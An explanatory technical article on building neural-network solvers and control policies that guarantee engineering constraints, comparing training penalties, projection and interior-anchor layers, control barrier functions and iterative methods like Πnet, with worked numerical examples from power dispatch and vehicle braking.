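# Learned solvers and control policies that respect constraints by design

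## What does it mean for a learned system to respect constraints by design?

Many engineering decisions have to stay within limits. A power station cannot produce more than its capacity, and a delivery robot must not run into people. Engineers have long handled such limits with numerical solvers, programs that search step by step for the best decision the limits allow, but this search can be too slow for some applications. A neural network is a function whose parameters are adjusted during training until its outputs fit some data or score well on some objective. It can produce a decision in a single pass, but an ordinary network does not guarantee that the decision is within the limits. Research on constraints "by design" tries to provide that guarantee by structuring the network, or the control loop around it, so that the limits hold whatever parameters training produces.

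### Two tasks

A learned solver maps the data of an optimisation problem directly to a candidate solution. Grontas, Terpin and colleagues (2025), in *Πnet*, write the problem as

minimise φ(y, x) subject to y ∈ C(x).

Here x is the context (whatever changes from one instance to the next), y is the decision and φ is the objective, usually a cost. C(x) is the feasible set, which contains all the decisions that satisfy the constraints for that context.

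Power dispatch is a common example. Every five minutes, US grid operators calculate how much each generator should produce and how much it should hold in reserve (Van Hentenryck, *Optimization Learning*, 2025). These amounts are the decision, and the demand across the grid is the context. Total output must equal total demand, reserves must reach a minimum, and each generator must stay within its own range. Because the grid changes slowly, operators repeatedly solve nearly the same problem, so it makes sense to learn the map from context to decision once and reuse it. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) reports that learned solvers return close-to-optimal answers to large problems in milliseconds, but that the lack of strong worst-case guarantees has held back their adoption.

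The other task is control, where a policy maps the current state of a system to an action. The standard description in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) amounts to u = π(s) for the policy and s′ = f(s, u, w) for the next state, where s is the current state, u is the action and w represents disturbances. For example, *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) trains a network to steer a simulated vehicle past two elliptical obstacles while keeping the control objective low. Unlike a dispatch answer, which is finished once the network produces it, a steering action changes the state from which the next action starts, and much of the difficulty in safe control comes from that.

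### Hard and soft constraints

A hard constraint is a condition that every output must satisfy, whereas violating a soft constraint only adds a penalty during training. Min and Azizan point out that ordinary networks already contain a few hard constraints. Whatever the network's parameters, a sigmoid unit keeps its output between 0 and 1, and a softmax layer produces non-negative numbers that sum to one.

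Those sets are the same for every input. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) distinguishes fixed sets like these, for instance the limits of a motor, from input-dependent constraints, whose feasible set changes with the input. Dispatch has both kinds. A generator's capacity is mostly fixed, but the total output that the generators must reach together changes with demand every five minutes. Input-dependent constraints are harder to build in because a designer can't work out the shape of the feasible set once and reuse it for every input.

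Some limits are soft in the problem itself. Van Hentenryck notes that US operators let a transmission line exceed its thermal limit, with a large penalty in the objective. The usual method is to add a slack variable ε ≥ 0, which relaxes the limit g ≤ 0 to g ≤ ε, and to penalise ε in the objective. Schoellig and colleagues cite a result for convex problems: if the penalty is linear and large enough, the softened problem has the same solution as the hard one whenever the hard one has a solution. This result does not carry over to trained networks, because it assumes a solver that minimises the penalised objective afresh for each instance, and a trained network does no minimisation when it runs.

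The choice between hard and soft constraints depends on how much harm a violation would do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation is catastrophic, as with collisions or voltage limits, and soft ones for preferences or exploration in simulation. It notes that hard constraints require an accurate model and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. Zhang and Sun (2025) make a similar distinction for radio networks in *Feasibility-Aware Learning-to-Optimize for Wireless Resource Allocation*, and accept soft methods where strict feasibility is not essential.

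### Why a penalty in training gives no assurance

The simplest way to teach a network about a constraint is to add a penalty to its training loss, typically ρ · max(0, violation) averaged over sample inputs, where ρ sets the weight on violations. The penalty is used only during training, so the network doesn't check the constraints when it receives a new input. Van Hentenryck writes that, on dispatch-like problems, such a network "almost always violates constraints on unseen instances" even with carefully adjusted penalties, because it is still a regression and makes errors.

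In *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints*, Wiedemann, Jacquier and Gonon (2026) fitted a neural network to 100 noisy data points, where the fitted curve should never slope downwards. They penalised negative slopes at 200 positions during training, then checked the slope at 10,000. With the penalty, the network passed this check in only two of 100 runs from different random starts, but the failures were small. On average, about 0.6% of positions had a negative slope, and the worst slope was around −0.0003, compared with 24% and −1.2 without the penalty.

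Violations persist partly because a penalty has no effect once the constraint holds. The data-fitting term then drives the slope back below zero, and the penalty corrects it only afterwards. Wiedemann and colleagues support this with a separate test that had no data to fit, in which the penalty-trained network reached feasibility and stayed feasible. Sampling also contributes to the violations. With a more flexible network, the penalty fell to zero at the training positions while violations remained between them. Adding inputs makes this problem worse. In a related test on convex functions, the penalty method's largest violation grew about tenfold when the input dimensions increased from two to three and the same number of sample points had to cover a larger space.

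Those results all came from inside the region the training covered. Min and Azizan trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested between −2 and 2, on a function with forbidden regions. The largest violation averaged 3.70 for a network trained with a penalty, slightly worse than the 3.16 for a plain network. On the steering task, the penalty cut the largest violation accumulated along a trajectory from about 158 to about 7. In the trajectory they plot, the penalty-trained vehicle appears to clear the obstacles, which is possible despite the violations because the constraint is stricter than avoiding collisions. These results are typical of penalties, which are often useful, sometimes very useful, but don't guarantee that the constraints will hold on the next input.

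### Exact satisfaction is almost never learned

*Constraint Unlearnability in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, a preprint of July 2026, proves that under certain conditions a large network almost never learns an exact rule from data that obey it. The rule must be an equality that applies to each output separately, g(f(x)) = 0, such as "the outputs sum to one". The network's activation functions must be real-analytic, a kind of smoothness that sigmoid, tanh and GELU have but the popular ReLU lacks. For a network with one output, the number of parameters must exceed the number of training points plus one. The set of all parameter settings that fit the training data perfectly must also be connected, which is known to be false for some datasets.

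The proof twice uses the fact that a real-analytic function on a connected domain is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume.

1. For fixed parameters, g(f(x)) is such a function of the input x. So the network obeys the rule everywhere or breaks it at almost every input. Nothing in between is possible.
2. Now fix an input x₀ outside the training data and vary the parameters within M. The error at x₀ is again real-analytic. It cannot be zero throughout M, because the spare parameters allow the network to fit all the training data and also give a rule-breaking answer at x₀. So the settings that obey the rule at x₀ fill zero volume within M, and those that obey it everywhere fill no more.

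A layer such as softmax escapes the theorem because it makes the rule true for every parameter setting.

The preprint also concludes that gradient descent, the usual training method, almost surely ends at a rule-breaking network, but this is less well supported than the theorem. The good settings have zero volume in the full parameter space, so training misses them after any finite number of steps. But M has zero volume there too, and the argument assumes that training converges to M, so missing a set at every finite step does not rule out converging to it. The conclusion therefore depends on an argument about the limit, which the preprint borrows from work on saddle points without carrying it out.

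How much should this worry an engineer? Less than the title suggests. The theorem covers exact satisfaction only, and a network that misses an equality by one part in a billion counts as a failure. Inequalities such as "stay below capacity" fall outside it, and they are easier anyway, since an output can sit well inside the limit with room for error. The measurements matter more, and they do show the same split. When Min and Azizan trained a learned solver with penalties on a problem with 50 inequalities and 50 equalities, it met the inequalities to the precision they report and missed all 50 equalities, with the largest miss averaging 0.4. (Their networks use ReLU, so the theorem does not explain the result.)

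### Three promises that sound alike

A system that "respects constraints" might come with any of three promises, and papers do not always make clear which one they mean.

The narrowest guarantee is that the output for a given input lies in the feasible set. A constraint layer, a final layer that moves the raw output into that set, offers this guarantee. However, *ShardNet* (2026) points out that layers which correct the output in repeated steps satisfy general nonlinear constraints only to within a tolerance, so small violations can still occur.

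Lasting safety means that a system's state stays within its limits at every future moment. Guaranteeing this requires an invariant set, which is a set of states that the controlled system never leaves once inside, and this set must lie within the limits.

Some guarantees only limit how often a constraint is violated. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) places constraints that hold with probability p between guaranteed constraints and encouraged ones. *Everywhere Learning* (Boero, Hounie and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee of this kind for trained networks: with high confidence, the network satisfies the constraint on all but a small share ε of inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training samples. Even a small share can mean frequent violations. If a controller acts ten times a second and one action in a thousand breaks a limit, it breaks a limit about every 100 seconds.

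A limit on the average violation is weaker still. Boero and colleagues stress that it bounds neither how often violations occur nor how large they are on single inputs. Suppose a network exceeds limit A by 1 unit during the day and stays 2 units below it at night, while it stays 2 units below limit B during the day and exceeds it by 1 unit at night. If day and night inputs are equally common, the network meets both limits on average with half a unit to spare, even though it breaks one of them on every input.

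### A car that obeys every limit and crashes

A feasible output does not guarantee lasting safety. Suppose a car drives towards a wall at 10 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s². The stopping distance is v²/(2b), where v is the speed and b is the braking limit, so the car needs 100/10 = 10 metres to stop. If it is closer than that when it starts braking, it will hit the wall even though every braking command is within the limit.

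Suppose a car is 8 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 10 m/s. Its state satisfies the constraint "do not touch the wall". A constraint layer can guarantee that every braking command stays within 5 m/s², and full braking is a feasible output. But even under full braking, the car hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at roughly 4.5 m/s, and every other permitted action also ends in a crash.

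The mistake was to coast for 0.2 seconds earlier, when the car was 11 metres away and could still have stopped with a metre to spare. Coasting broke no limit, but it brought the car to 9 metres, where no policy could stop it in time.

Roboticists call such situations inevitable collision states. *Inevitable collision states* defines them as states from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the system does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, shows that for a simple moving mass the region of such states grows with the square of the speed. For systems without momentum, the region shrinks to the obstacles themselves, so the gap in this example closes. For more complicated systems, he knew of no practical way to determine accurately which states belong to the region.

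With d for the distance to the wall and v for the car's speed, the safe states are those with d ≥ v²/10. Under full braking the margin d − v²/10 stays constant, so a car that starts with a non-negative margin can always keep it. A control barrier function is a function like this margin, and it limits each action according to the current state. Here, the car must brake fully once the margin reaches zero. Once someone has found the right constraint, a controller can keep the system safe over time by choosing an action that satisfies it at every step. Finding that constraint requires knowing how hard the car can brake. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 12.5 metres to stop, but the same rule lets it wait until the wall is 10 metres away, so it crashes.

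The table sets out the main families of methods, two of which need defining first. Model predictive control (MPC) solves a constrained planning problem at every step and applies only the first planned action. A safety filter can be added to any policy and changes a proposed action only when that action could lead to a violation.

| Family | Promise | What the designer must know beforehand |
|---|---|---|
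| Penalty in training | None for a new input; usually fewer or smaller violations | How to measure a violation; typical inputs |
| Constraint layer | This output is feasible, exactly or to a tolerance | The constraints for each input, and that some output satisfies them |
| Control barrier function | The state stays in the safe set | A model of the system and a valid barrier function |
| MPC | The state stays within limits as long as a feasible plan exists at every step | A model, bounds on its errors, and usually an invariant set where plans can end |
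| Predictive safety filter | The same as MPC, for any policy behind it | The same as MPC; the final set can be small |
| Safe reinforcement learning with an expected-cost limit | Violations stay within a budget on average | A cost for violations and a budget; a model is optional |

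## How can a network's output be kept inside constraints in one step?

The sigmoid and softmax functions of ordinary networks can serve as constraint layers for simple limits. If a generator must produce between l and u megawatts, the layer can return l + (u − l)σ(z), where z is the network's raw output and σ is the sigmoid. The limits l and u can change with the input. For several generators, softmax turns the raw outputs z₁, …, zₙ into shares by dividing each exp(zᵢ) by the sum of all the exp(zⱼ). Multiplying these shares by the demand gives power outputs that always add up to the demand. *RAYEN* (Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues, 2023) also describes using ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, to keep outputs non-negative, and rescaling a vector to a fixed length to keep it on some spheres and ellipsoids.

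These functions fail once several constraints involve the same outputs. Suppose three generators must supply 100 MW in total and none can exceed 50 MW. If softmax gives shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is right but the first generator is 10 MW over its limit. Cutting it to 50 MW leaves the total 10 MW short.

Softmax also solves an optimisation problem. Among all shares that sum to one, it gives those closest to exp(z₁), …, exp(zₙ) in KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Design Linear Constrained Neural Layers with Implicit Convex Optimization* extends this idea to a layer for general linear constraints and shows that softmax and tanh are special cases of it. That layer has to run an optimisation procedure to find its output, but a formula is enough when there is a single constraint and closeness is measured by straight-line distance.

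### One linear constraint

A linear constraint on the outputs y has the form aᵀy ≤ b, where a is a list of weights and aᵀy is the weighted sum a₁y₁ + … + aₙyₙ. Let f be the network's raw output. If f breaks the constraint, an orthogonal projection moves it to the nearest point that satisfies it. The shortest route runs along a, because movement at right angles to a leaves the weighted sum unchanged and only adds distance. Subtracting t·a from f lowers the weighted sum from aᵀf to aᵀf − t‖a‖², where ‖a‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The result equals b when t = (aᵀf − b)/‖a‖². If f already satisfies the constraint, the right choice is t = 0, and ReLU covers both cases:

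P(f) = f − a · ReLU(aᵀf − b) / ‖a‖².

Min and Azizan take this formula from earlier work on control and illustrate it with a network whose first output must be at least x times its second, where x is the input. Here a = [−1; x] and b = 0. If the network returns f = [3; 5] at x = 1, then aᵀf = −3 + 5 = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so t = 1 and the layer returns [3; 5] − [−1; 1] = [4; 4]. At x = 2 the feasible set is different, so the layer uses a = [−1; 2] in the same formula and the same raw output becomes [4.4; 2.2].

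### Several constraints at once

Applying the formula to one constraint after another doesn't work in general, because satisfying one can break another. Suppose the constraints are y₁ ≤ 1 and y₂ ≤ y₁, and the raw output is [0; 4], which breaks only the second. Projecting onto the second constraint gives [2; 2], which breaks the first. Projecting that onto the first gives [1; 2], which breaks the second again. Repeating the two projections gives points that approach [1; 1] but never reach it.

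HardNet-Aff, the main layer that Min and Azizan propose, corrects all the constraints together. It takes them as the rows of a matrix A(x), with lower limits bˡ(x) and upper limits bᵘ(x):

bˡ(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ bᵘ(x).

A one-sided constraint has an infinite limit on its other side, and an equality has two equal limits. Leaving out the x, the layer computes

P(f) = f + A⁺[ReLU(bˡ − Af) − ReLU(Af − bᵘ)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

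The bracket lists how far each row's value must rise or fall. The matrix A⁺, called a pseudoinverse, converts that list into the smallest change in the outputs that produces exactly those rises and falls. Since AA⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying the formula by A shows that a row that was too high ends at its upper limit, a row that was too low ends at its lower limit, and every other row keeps its value.

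In the example, the first row needs no change and the second has to fall by 4. The only way to do this is to lower y₂ by 4 while y₁ stays at 0, so the layer returns [0; 0]. This point is feasible and took one step to reach, but it lies 4 units from the raw output, while another feasible point, [1; 1], lies about 3.2 units away. HardNet-Aff moves parallel to the boundaries of the constraints that the raw output already meets, so it can't break them but sometimes moves further than necessary.

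HardNet-Aff can change the output much more than necessary when two constraints nearly coincide. Suppose y₁ and y₁ + 0.01y₂ each have an upper limit, and the raw output exceeds only the first, by 1. Lowering y₁ by 1 would satisfy both limits. HardNet-Aff also keeps y₁ + 0.01y₂ at its original value, so it has to raise y₂ by 100.

In another one-step method for equality constraints, the network predicts some of the outputs and the layer solves the equations for the rest. Min and Azizan point out that this fails when no single choice of predicted outputs works for every input. With the equation x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1, y₂ must be −1 at x = 0 and y₁ must be 1 at x = 1, so neither output can be freely predicted for every input. HardNet-Aff handles this equation because it doesn't require choosing which outputs to predict and which to solve for.

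On the extrapolation test where penalties did no better than a plain network, HardNet-Aff had no violations and a mean squared error of 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the plain network. Some of that gain comes from the constraints themselves, which rule out many wrong values that a plain network can produce outside the range of the training data.

### Redundant and overlapping constraints

HardNet-Aff requires A to have full row rank, meaning that no row is a linear combination of the others, because otherwise AAᵀ has no inverse. A therefore cannot have more rows than the network has outputs. Even the simplest dispatch problem breaks this rule, since n generators give n outputs but n + 1 rows, one for each generator's capacity and one for the total. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* ran into the same problem when it applied HardNet-Aff to portfolios with a fixed total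 and a cap on each asset. It had to use an approximate correction instead and add an exact projection at test time.

As a smaller example of the problem, suppose a network has one output, with constraints y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2, and it returns f = 3. Meeting the first constraint requires lowering y by 2 and meeting the second requires lowering it by 1, and HardNet-Aff is designed to make both corrections exactly. The ordinary (Moore–Penrose) pseudoinverse exists even without full row rank, and here it equals [½, ½], so it averages the two corrections and lowers y by 1.5. The result is 1.5, which violates y ≤ 1. Without the looser constraint, which is redundant, the layer would have returned the correct answer of 1. An engineer could delete that constraint by hand, but when constraints depend on the input, the redundant ones may differ from input to input, and in dispatch there may be none to delete.

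Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, avoid the rank requirement by handling small groups of constraints separately. They write the constraints as Ay ≤ b, with each equality as a pair of inequalities. If the raw output satisfies everything, the layer leaves it alone. Otherwise the layer does the following:

1. For every subset of constraints, up to as many as there are outputs, it computes a candidate meant to meet those constraints with equality.
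2. It discards the candidates that break any constraint.
3. It returns the remaining candidate nearest to f.

For the constraints y ≤ 1 and y ≤ 2, the candidates are 1 and 2. The candidate 2 violates y ≤ 1, so the layer returns 1.

If the feasible set isn't empty, at least one candidate is feasible. Any nonempty region bounded by linear constraints has a face that contains no smaller face, such as a corner of a polygon. The points on this face are exactly those where certain independent constraints hold with equality. There are never more of these constraints than outputs, so they form one of the subsets in the first step. The candidate for that subset lies on the face, where every point is feasible.

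For a subset γ, the candidate is

P_γ = f − A_γ⁺(A_γf − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)w.

The first two terms project f onto the chosen constraints. In the third, the null-space term, w comes from a second trained network. The matrix in front of w removes any part that would change the values of the chosen constraints, so w can only move the candidate along the face. With w = 0 the layer returns the nearest feasible point, and a trained w can move the output to another point on the face if that lowers the loss.

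This slide can make the output jump. Suppose the only constraint is y₂ ≤ 0 and w = [1; 0]. The raw output [3; 0] is feasible and stays unchanged, but [3; 0.001] violates the constraint and moves to [4; 0]. Zhao and colleagues note that ties between candidates can also cause jumps. Such jumps could matter for a controller that sends commands to a motor.

The larger problem is the number of subsets. In one test of CAffNet, the network had five outputs, with five inequalities and three equalities. Each equality counts as two inequalities, which makes 11 constraints. Subsets of one to five constraints number 11 + 55 + 165 + 330 + 462 = 1,023. A reduced version uses only single constraints and subsets of the largest size, 11 + 462 = 473, and cut the running time by about 45%. It keeps the guarantee if the feasible region has corners, though it may miss the nearest point when that point lies on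 an edge. The reduction doesn't help much on big problems. With 50 outputs and 100 constraints, the full version needs about 7 × 10²⁹ subsets and the reduced one about 10²⁹. CAffNet therefore suits small problems, such as a controller with a handful of actions.

In a test with two upper and two lower limits on a single output, CAffNet had no violations, while HardNet-Aff's largest violation averaged 0.0033 over five runs, even with an added penalty. The paper also reports that CAffNet's squared error was 73% lower than that of a penalty-trained network, but this figure is less reliable because the standard deviation of the penalty-trained network's error exceeded its mean.

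### Starting from a point inside

Projections start from a point that may be infeasible and move it into the feasible set. Other layers start from an anchor, a point strictly inside the feasible set, and limit how far the output can move from it. These layers need the set to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

Tabas and Zhang (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Model Predictive Control Using Neural Networks*, used a gauge map for this. The gauge of a point v, written γ(v), measures how far out it lies from the anchor relative to the boundary. It is 0 at the anchor, 0.5 halfway to the boundary and 1 on the boundary. If the constraints are Fv ≤ g, with v measured from the anchor, the gauge is the largest of the ratios Fᵢv/gᵢ. A network can easily keep its outputs inside a cube by clamping each of them between −1 and 1. The gauge map then shifts each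 point of the cube along its ray until it has the same gauge in the feasible set:

G(v) = v · γ_cube(v) / γ_set(v).

Suppose the feasible set is the triangle y₁ ≥ −1, y₂ ≥ −1, y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, with the anchor at the origin. In two dimensions the cube is a square, and the point [0.5; 0.5] lies halfway to its edge, so its gauge with respect to the square is 0.5. The same point lies on the edge of the triangle, so its gauge with respect to the triangle is 1. The map multiplies the point by 0.5/1 and returns [0.25; 0.25], which is halfway to the triangle's edge.

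Each point of the cube corresponds to exactly one point of the feasible set, so the network can reach all of the interior. Tabas and Zhang saw this as an advantage over projection, which they thought might favour the boundary even when the best answer lies inside. Their feasible set changed with the state, so they needed an anchor for every state. Finding one generally means solving a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) for each state, or storing the solutions in advance. In their test system, with three state variables, one simple formula gave an anchor for every state, but they had no guarantee that such a formula exists for other systems.

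RAYEN constrains the output without using the cube. Before training, it removes redundant linear constraints, restricts the problem to directions that preserve the equalities, and finds an anchor point inside the set. The network then outputs a step from the anchor. The layer takes the full step if it ends inside the set and otherwise stops at the boundary. To do this in one pass, Tordesillas and colleagues derived formulas for the distance to the boundary. The formulas cover linear and convex quadratic constraints, as well as second-order cone constraints and linear matrix inequalities, two broader convex families common in robotics. The researchers report that 1,000 quadratic constraints on 1,000 outputs added only 8 milliseconds of computation.

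RAYEN assumes a fixed feasible set. Min and Azizan point out that if the set changes with the input, the layer needs a new anchor each time. It may also need to repeat its preparation, which includes solving a sequence of linear programs to remove redundant constraints. Repeating that step alone would cancel much of the speed advantage.

### How projection removes part of the training gradient

Training a network with its constraint layer in place gives much better results than attaching the layer after training. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* compares the two approaches on a set of quadratic problems, using RAYEN as the constraint layer. The average relative optimality gap was 0.03 when the layer was in place from the start of training and 0.18 when it was attached afterward.

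Training through a layer depends on its Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives that describes how each final output responds to each raw output. The gradient of the loss passes backwards through this matrix on its way to the network's parameters. When the raw output breaks a single constraint, differentiating the projection formula gives

J = I − aaᵀ/‖a‖².

Multiplying J by a gives a − a(aᵀa)/‖a‖² = 0. So J removes the gradient's component along a, the direction that leads from the boundary back into the feasible set.

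In the earlier example, a = [−1; 1], the layer moved [3; 5] to [4; 4], and every entry of J is ½. If the correct answer is [6; 2], which is well inside the feasible set, and the loss is half the squared distance to it, then the gradient at [4; 4] is [−2; 2]. J turns this gradient into [0; 0], so the training example contributes nothing to the network's next update, even though a better feasible output exists. This loss of signal is known as gradient saturation.

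HardNet-Aff can lose even more of the gradient. If the raw output breaks as many independent constraints as there are outputs, the layer sends it to the point where all their boundaries meet, and J is zero in every direction. RAYEN instead loses the gradient in the radial direction, because once a step hits the boundary, making it longer or slightly shorter doesn't change the output. With equality constraints, the missing gradient does no harm, because all feasible outputs have the same value in the direction where it is missing, so there is nothing to learn in that direction.

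The soft-radial map avoids saturation by never quite reaching the boundary. Let u be the raw output, u₀ the anchor, and q(u) the point where clipping along the ray from the anchor would put u. The layer returns

p(u) = u₀ + r(‖u − u₀‖²) · (q(u) − u₀).

Here r is a function that increases with distance and approaches 1 without reaching it. One option is r(ρ) = ε + (1 − ε)ρ/(ρ + λ), with constants 0 < ε < 1 and λ > 0. For linear constraints, the layer finds q(u) by computing one ratio per constraint, as with the gauge. For other convex sets, it may have to search along the ray.

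Two raw outputs on the same ray land on different points, because the distance from the anchor keeps growing along the ray. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* proves that the map is one-to-one between all possible raw outputs and the interior of the feasible set. It also proves that the Jacobian is invertible wherever it exists, which is almost everywhere, so no direction of the gradient disappears completely.

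The table shows this calculation for a single output between −1 and 1, with the anchor at 0, ε = 0.05 and λ = 1. The slope is the factor by which the layer multiplies the gradient.

| Raw output | Clipped output | Slope when clipped | Soft-radial output | Soft-radial slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.991 | 0.0019 |

The slope at 10 is about 80 times smaller than at 2, so the gradient still fades when the raw output is far outside the set. The final output also never reaches the boundary, and getting within 0.001 of it takes a raw output of about 31. This matters for many practical problems, because a linear objective, such as the fuel cost in simple dispatch, has its optimum on the boundary. However, if raw outputs can go as far as M from the anchor, and M is at least the distance t̄ from the anchor to the optimum, then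 the best reachable loss exceeds the optimal loss by at most L(1 − r(M²))t̄, where L limits how fast the loss can change.

The layer also moves outputs that were already feasible, as in the first row, where 0.5 becomes 0.12. This makes it a poor choice for correcting a network that is already trained. It needs an anchor strictly inside the set and, like RAYEN, works best when the set is fixed. It can still handle a set that changes only in size, by working on a standard-sized copy and rescaling the result.

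Saturation can stall training, but a layer that avoids it won't necessarily produce better answers. In a ride-sharing test in the same paper, orthogonal projection met 72% of demand and the soft-radial layer met 84%, which fits the theory. But RAYEN and an adapted HardNet also reached 84%, even though both lose gradients at the boundary. When every optimum lay on the boundary, RAYEN did slightly better than the soft-radial layer, with a relative shortfall of 0.053 against 0.064.

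### What a constrained network can still represent

A good constraint layer should leave the network able to represent every function that obeys the constraints. A layer that always returned the same feasible point would satisfy the constraints but be useless. By the universal approximation theorem, a large enough ordinary network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Min and Azizan prove a constrained version for HardNet-Aff. For any continuous target function that obeys the constraints, and any error ε > 0, some network with the layer attached stays within ε of the target. They assume that every input has a feasible output, and that A has full row rank and varies continuously with the input.

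The proof compares the error before and after the correction. Let g be the target's value at some input and f the raw output there. Because g obeys the constraints, f can break them only to the extent that it differs from g, so the violation is at most ‖A‖ · ‖f − g‖, where the norm ‖A‖ of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. Turning a violation into a correction multiplies it by at most ‖A⁺‖. The formula has two ReLU terms, one for each side, and adding both to the original error gives

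‖g − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) · ‖g − f‖.

On a closed and bounded set of inputs, the factor in front never exceeds some finite number K. An ordinary network with error below ε/K is therefore accurate enough, and the universal approximation theorem guarantees that one exists.

K can be large, though. It is about 400 for the nearly coinciding limits on y₁ and y₁ + 0.01y₂, so the bound allows a raw error of 0.001 to grow to 0.4. Orthogonal projection has a factor of 1, because moving to the nearest point of a convex set never increases the distance to any point in the set.

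Zhao and colleagues state a similar theorem for CAffNet without the rank condition. Their proof has a gap because it compares the layer's output with a candidate that may be infeasible, and so may not be one the layer can output. The theorem still holds, because if the second network always outputs w = 0, the layer is an orthogonal projection and the factor of 1 applies.

The soft-radial map can't output points on the boundary of the constraint set, so the proof needs an extra step for targets that touch it. It first shrinks the target slightly towards the anchor, so that it lies strictly inside the set and within ε/2 of the original. Since the map is one-to-one, its inverse gives the raw outputs that would produce the shrunken target exactly. An ordinary network can approximate those raw outputs closely enough that the layer's output is within ε/2 of the shrunken target, and so within ε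 of the original.

All of these theorems concern what some network can represent. They don't establish how large it must be, how much data it needs, or whether training will find it. In the stalled example, a network with raw output [6; 2] exists and would be exactly right, but the gradient from that example is zero when the raw output is [3; 5]. Requiring a continuous target is also restrictive, because the best answer to an optimisation problem can jump when its data change slightly, for instance when one generator becomes cheaper than another. Min and Azizan also cover discontinuous targets, but they bound only an average of the error over all inputs, so errors near the jumps can still be large.

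## How are constraints enforced when no one-step formula exists?

One-step layers leave some important problems unsolved. Ordinary dispatch has more linear constraints than outputs, and a large grid has far too many subsets of constraints to try. Other problems have nonlinear constraints that change with the input, such as the equations that link voltages and power flows in an alternating-current grid. Layers for these problems approach a feasible point in repeated steps, as a numerical solver does. Training then needs a gradient through the whole search, and the search often has to stop slightly short of a feasible point.

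### A solver inside the network

A layer can use a numerical solver to compute the projection. For each raw output f, the solver finds the point y in C(x) that minimises ‖y − f‖². Because this objective is quadratic, the problem is a quadratic program when the constraints are linear. In 2017, Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter introduced OptNet, a network layer that solves quadratic programs. Later work extended the idea to convex programs in general, as Lastrucci and Schweidtmann (2025) recount in *ENFORCE*. HardNet-Cvx uses such layers for convex constraints that depend on the input. Min and Azizan present it as a conceptual framework and rely on existing differentiable solvers for the computation.

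The solver may take hundreds of steps, but the gradient depends only on where it ends. With linear constraints, some of them hold with equality at the nearest point y. Call their rows Ā and their limits b̄. The correction f − y must be a combination of those rows, so

f − y = Āᵀλ and Āy = b̄

for some list of weights λ. Now let f change by a small amount df, small enough that the same constraints stay active. Differentiating both equations and eliminating λ gives dy = (I − Ā⁺Ā)df. With a single active constraint this is the matrix I − aaᵀ/‖a‖² of the one-step projection, so a solver inside the network doesn't cure gradient saturation.

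The main drawback is the added computation, because every training example now requires a solver run. In *DC3*, Donti, Rolnick and Kolter (2021) expected such projection layers to be inefficient for that reason. In *FSNet*, Nguyen and Donti (2025) tried one on quadratic programs and found it about 3.6 times slower than the conventional solver the network was supposed to replace.

### Πnet: two easy projections in turn

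Πnet, the layer that Grontas and colleagues built for convex constraints, also computes the orthogonal projection, but with a method made for that one task. It splits a difficult set into two sets that are easy to project onto. Suppose the constraints are Ey = q and l ≤ Cy ≤ u. Πnet adds auxiliary variables v = Cy and defines

- an affine set A, which contains all pairs (y, v) with Ey = q and Cy − v = 0
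- a simple set K, which contains all pairs with l ≤ v ≤ u.

A point in both sets satisfies every constraint. Projecting onto A is done with a matrix formula, and projecting onto K only requires clamping each entry of v between its limits. The same approach works for second-order cones and several other convex sets, with a different simple set K.

Projecting onto the two sets in turn would find some feasible point but not, in general, the nearest one. Πnet instead uses the Douglas–Rachford algorithm, which carries a running vector s from step to step:

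1. z = the projection of s onto A.
2. t = the projection of (2z − s + 2σf)/(1 + 2σ) onto K.
3. s is replaced by s + ω(t − z).

The point 2z − s is the mirror image of s on the other side of A. The term with f pulls the result towards the raw output, so the algorithm ends at the nearest feasible point. The auxiliary variables have no raw value, so for them the second step projects 2z − s alone. The third step adds the remaining difference between z and t to s. Once z and t are equal, s stops changing, and their common value lies in both sets. The constants σ > 0 and 0 < ω < 2 affect only the speed of convergence.

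Take the three generators that must supply 100 MW with at most 50 MW each, and the raw output [60; 30; 10]. The limits apply to single outputs, so no auxiliary variables are necessary. Let σ = ½, ω = 1, and start with s = f. The total is already right, so z = [60; 30; 10]. The second step clamps the first generator and gives t = [50; 30; 10], which becomes the new s. This s adds up to only 90, so projecting it onto A raises each generator by 3.33 MW, and the search continues:

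| Step | z | Total of z | Excess over 50 MW | Total of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [60; 30; 10] | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | [53.3; 33.3; 13.3] | 100 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| 3 | [51.1; 34.4; 14.4] | 100 | 1.1 | 98.9 |
| 4 | [50.4; 34.8; 14.8] | 100 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

The excess falls to a third of its previous value at each step, and z approaches [50; 35; 15], the nearest feasible point. After any finite number of steps, z meets the total exactly but slightly exceeds the limit, while t stays within the limit but misses the total. Πnet returns z, so a finite run satisfies the equalities exactly (apart from rounding error) but the inequalities only approximately, as Grontas and colleagues point out.

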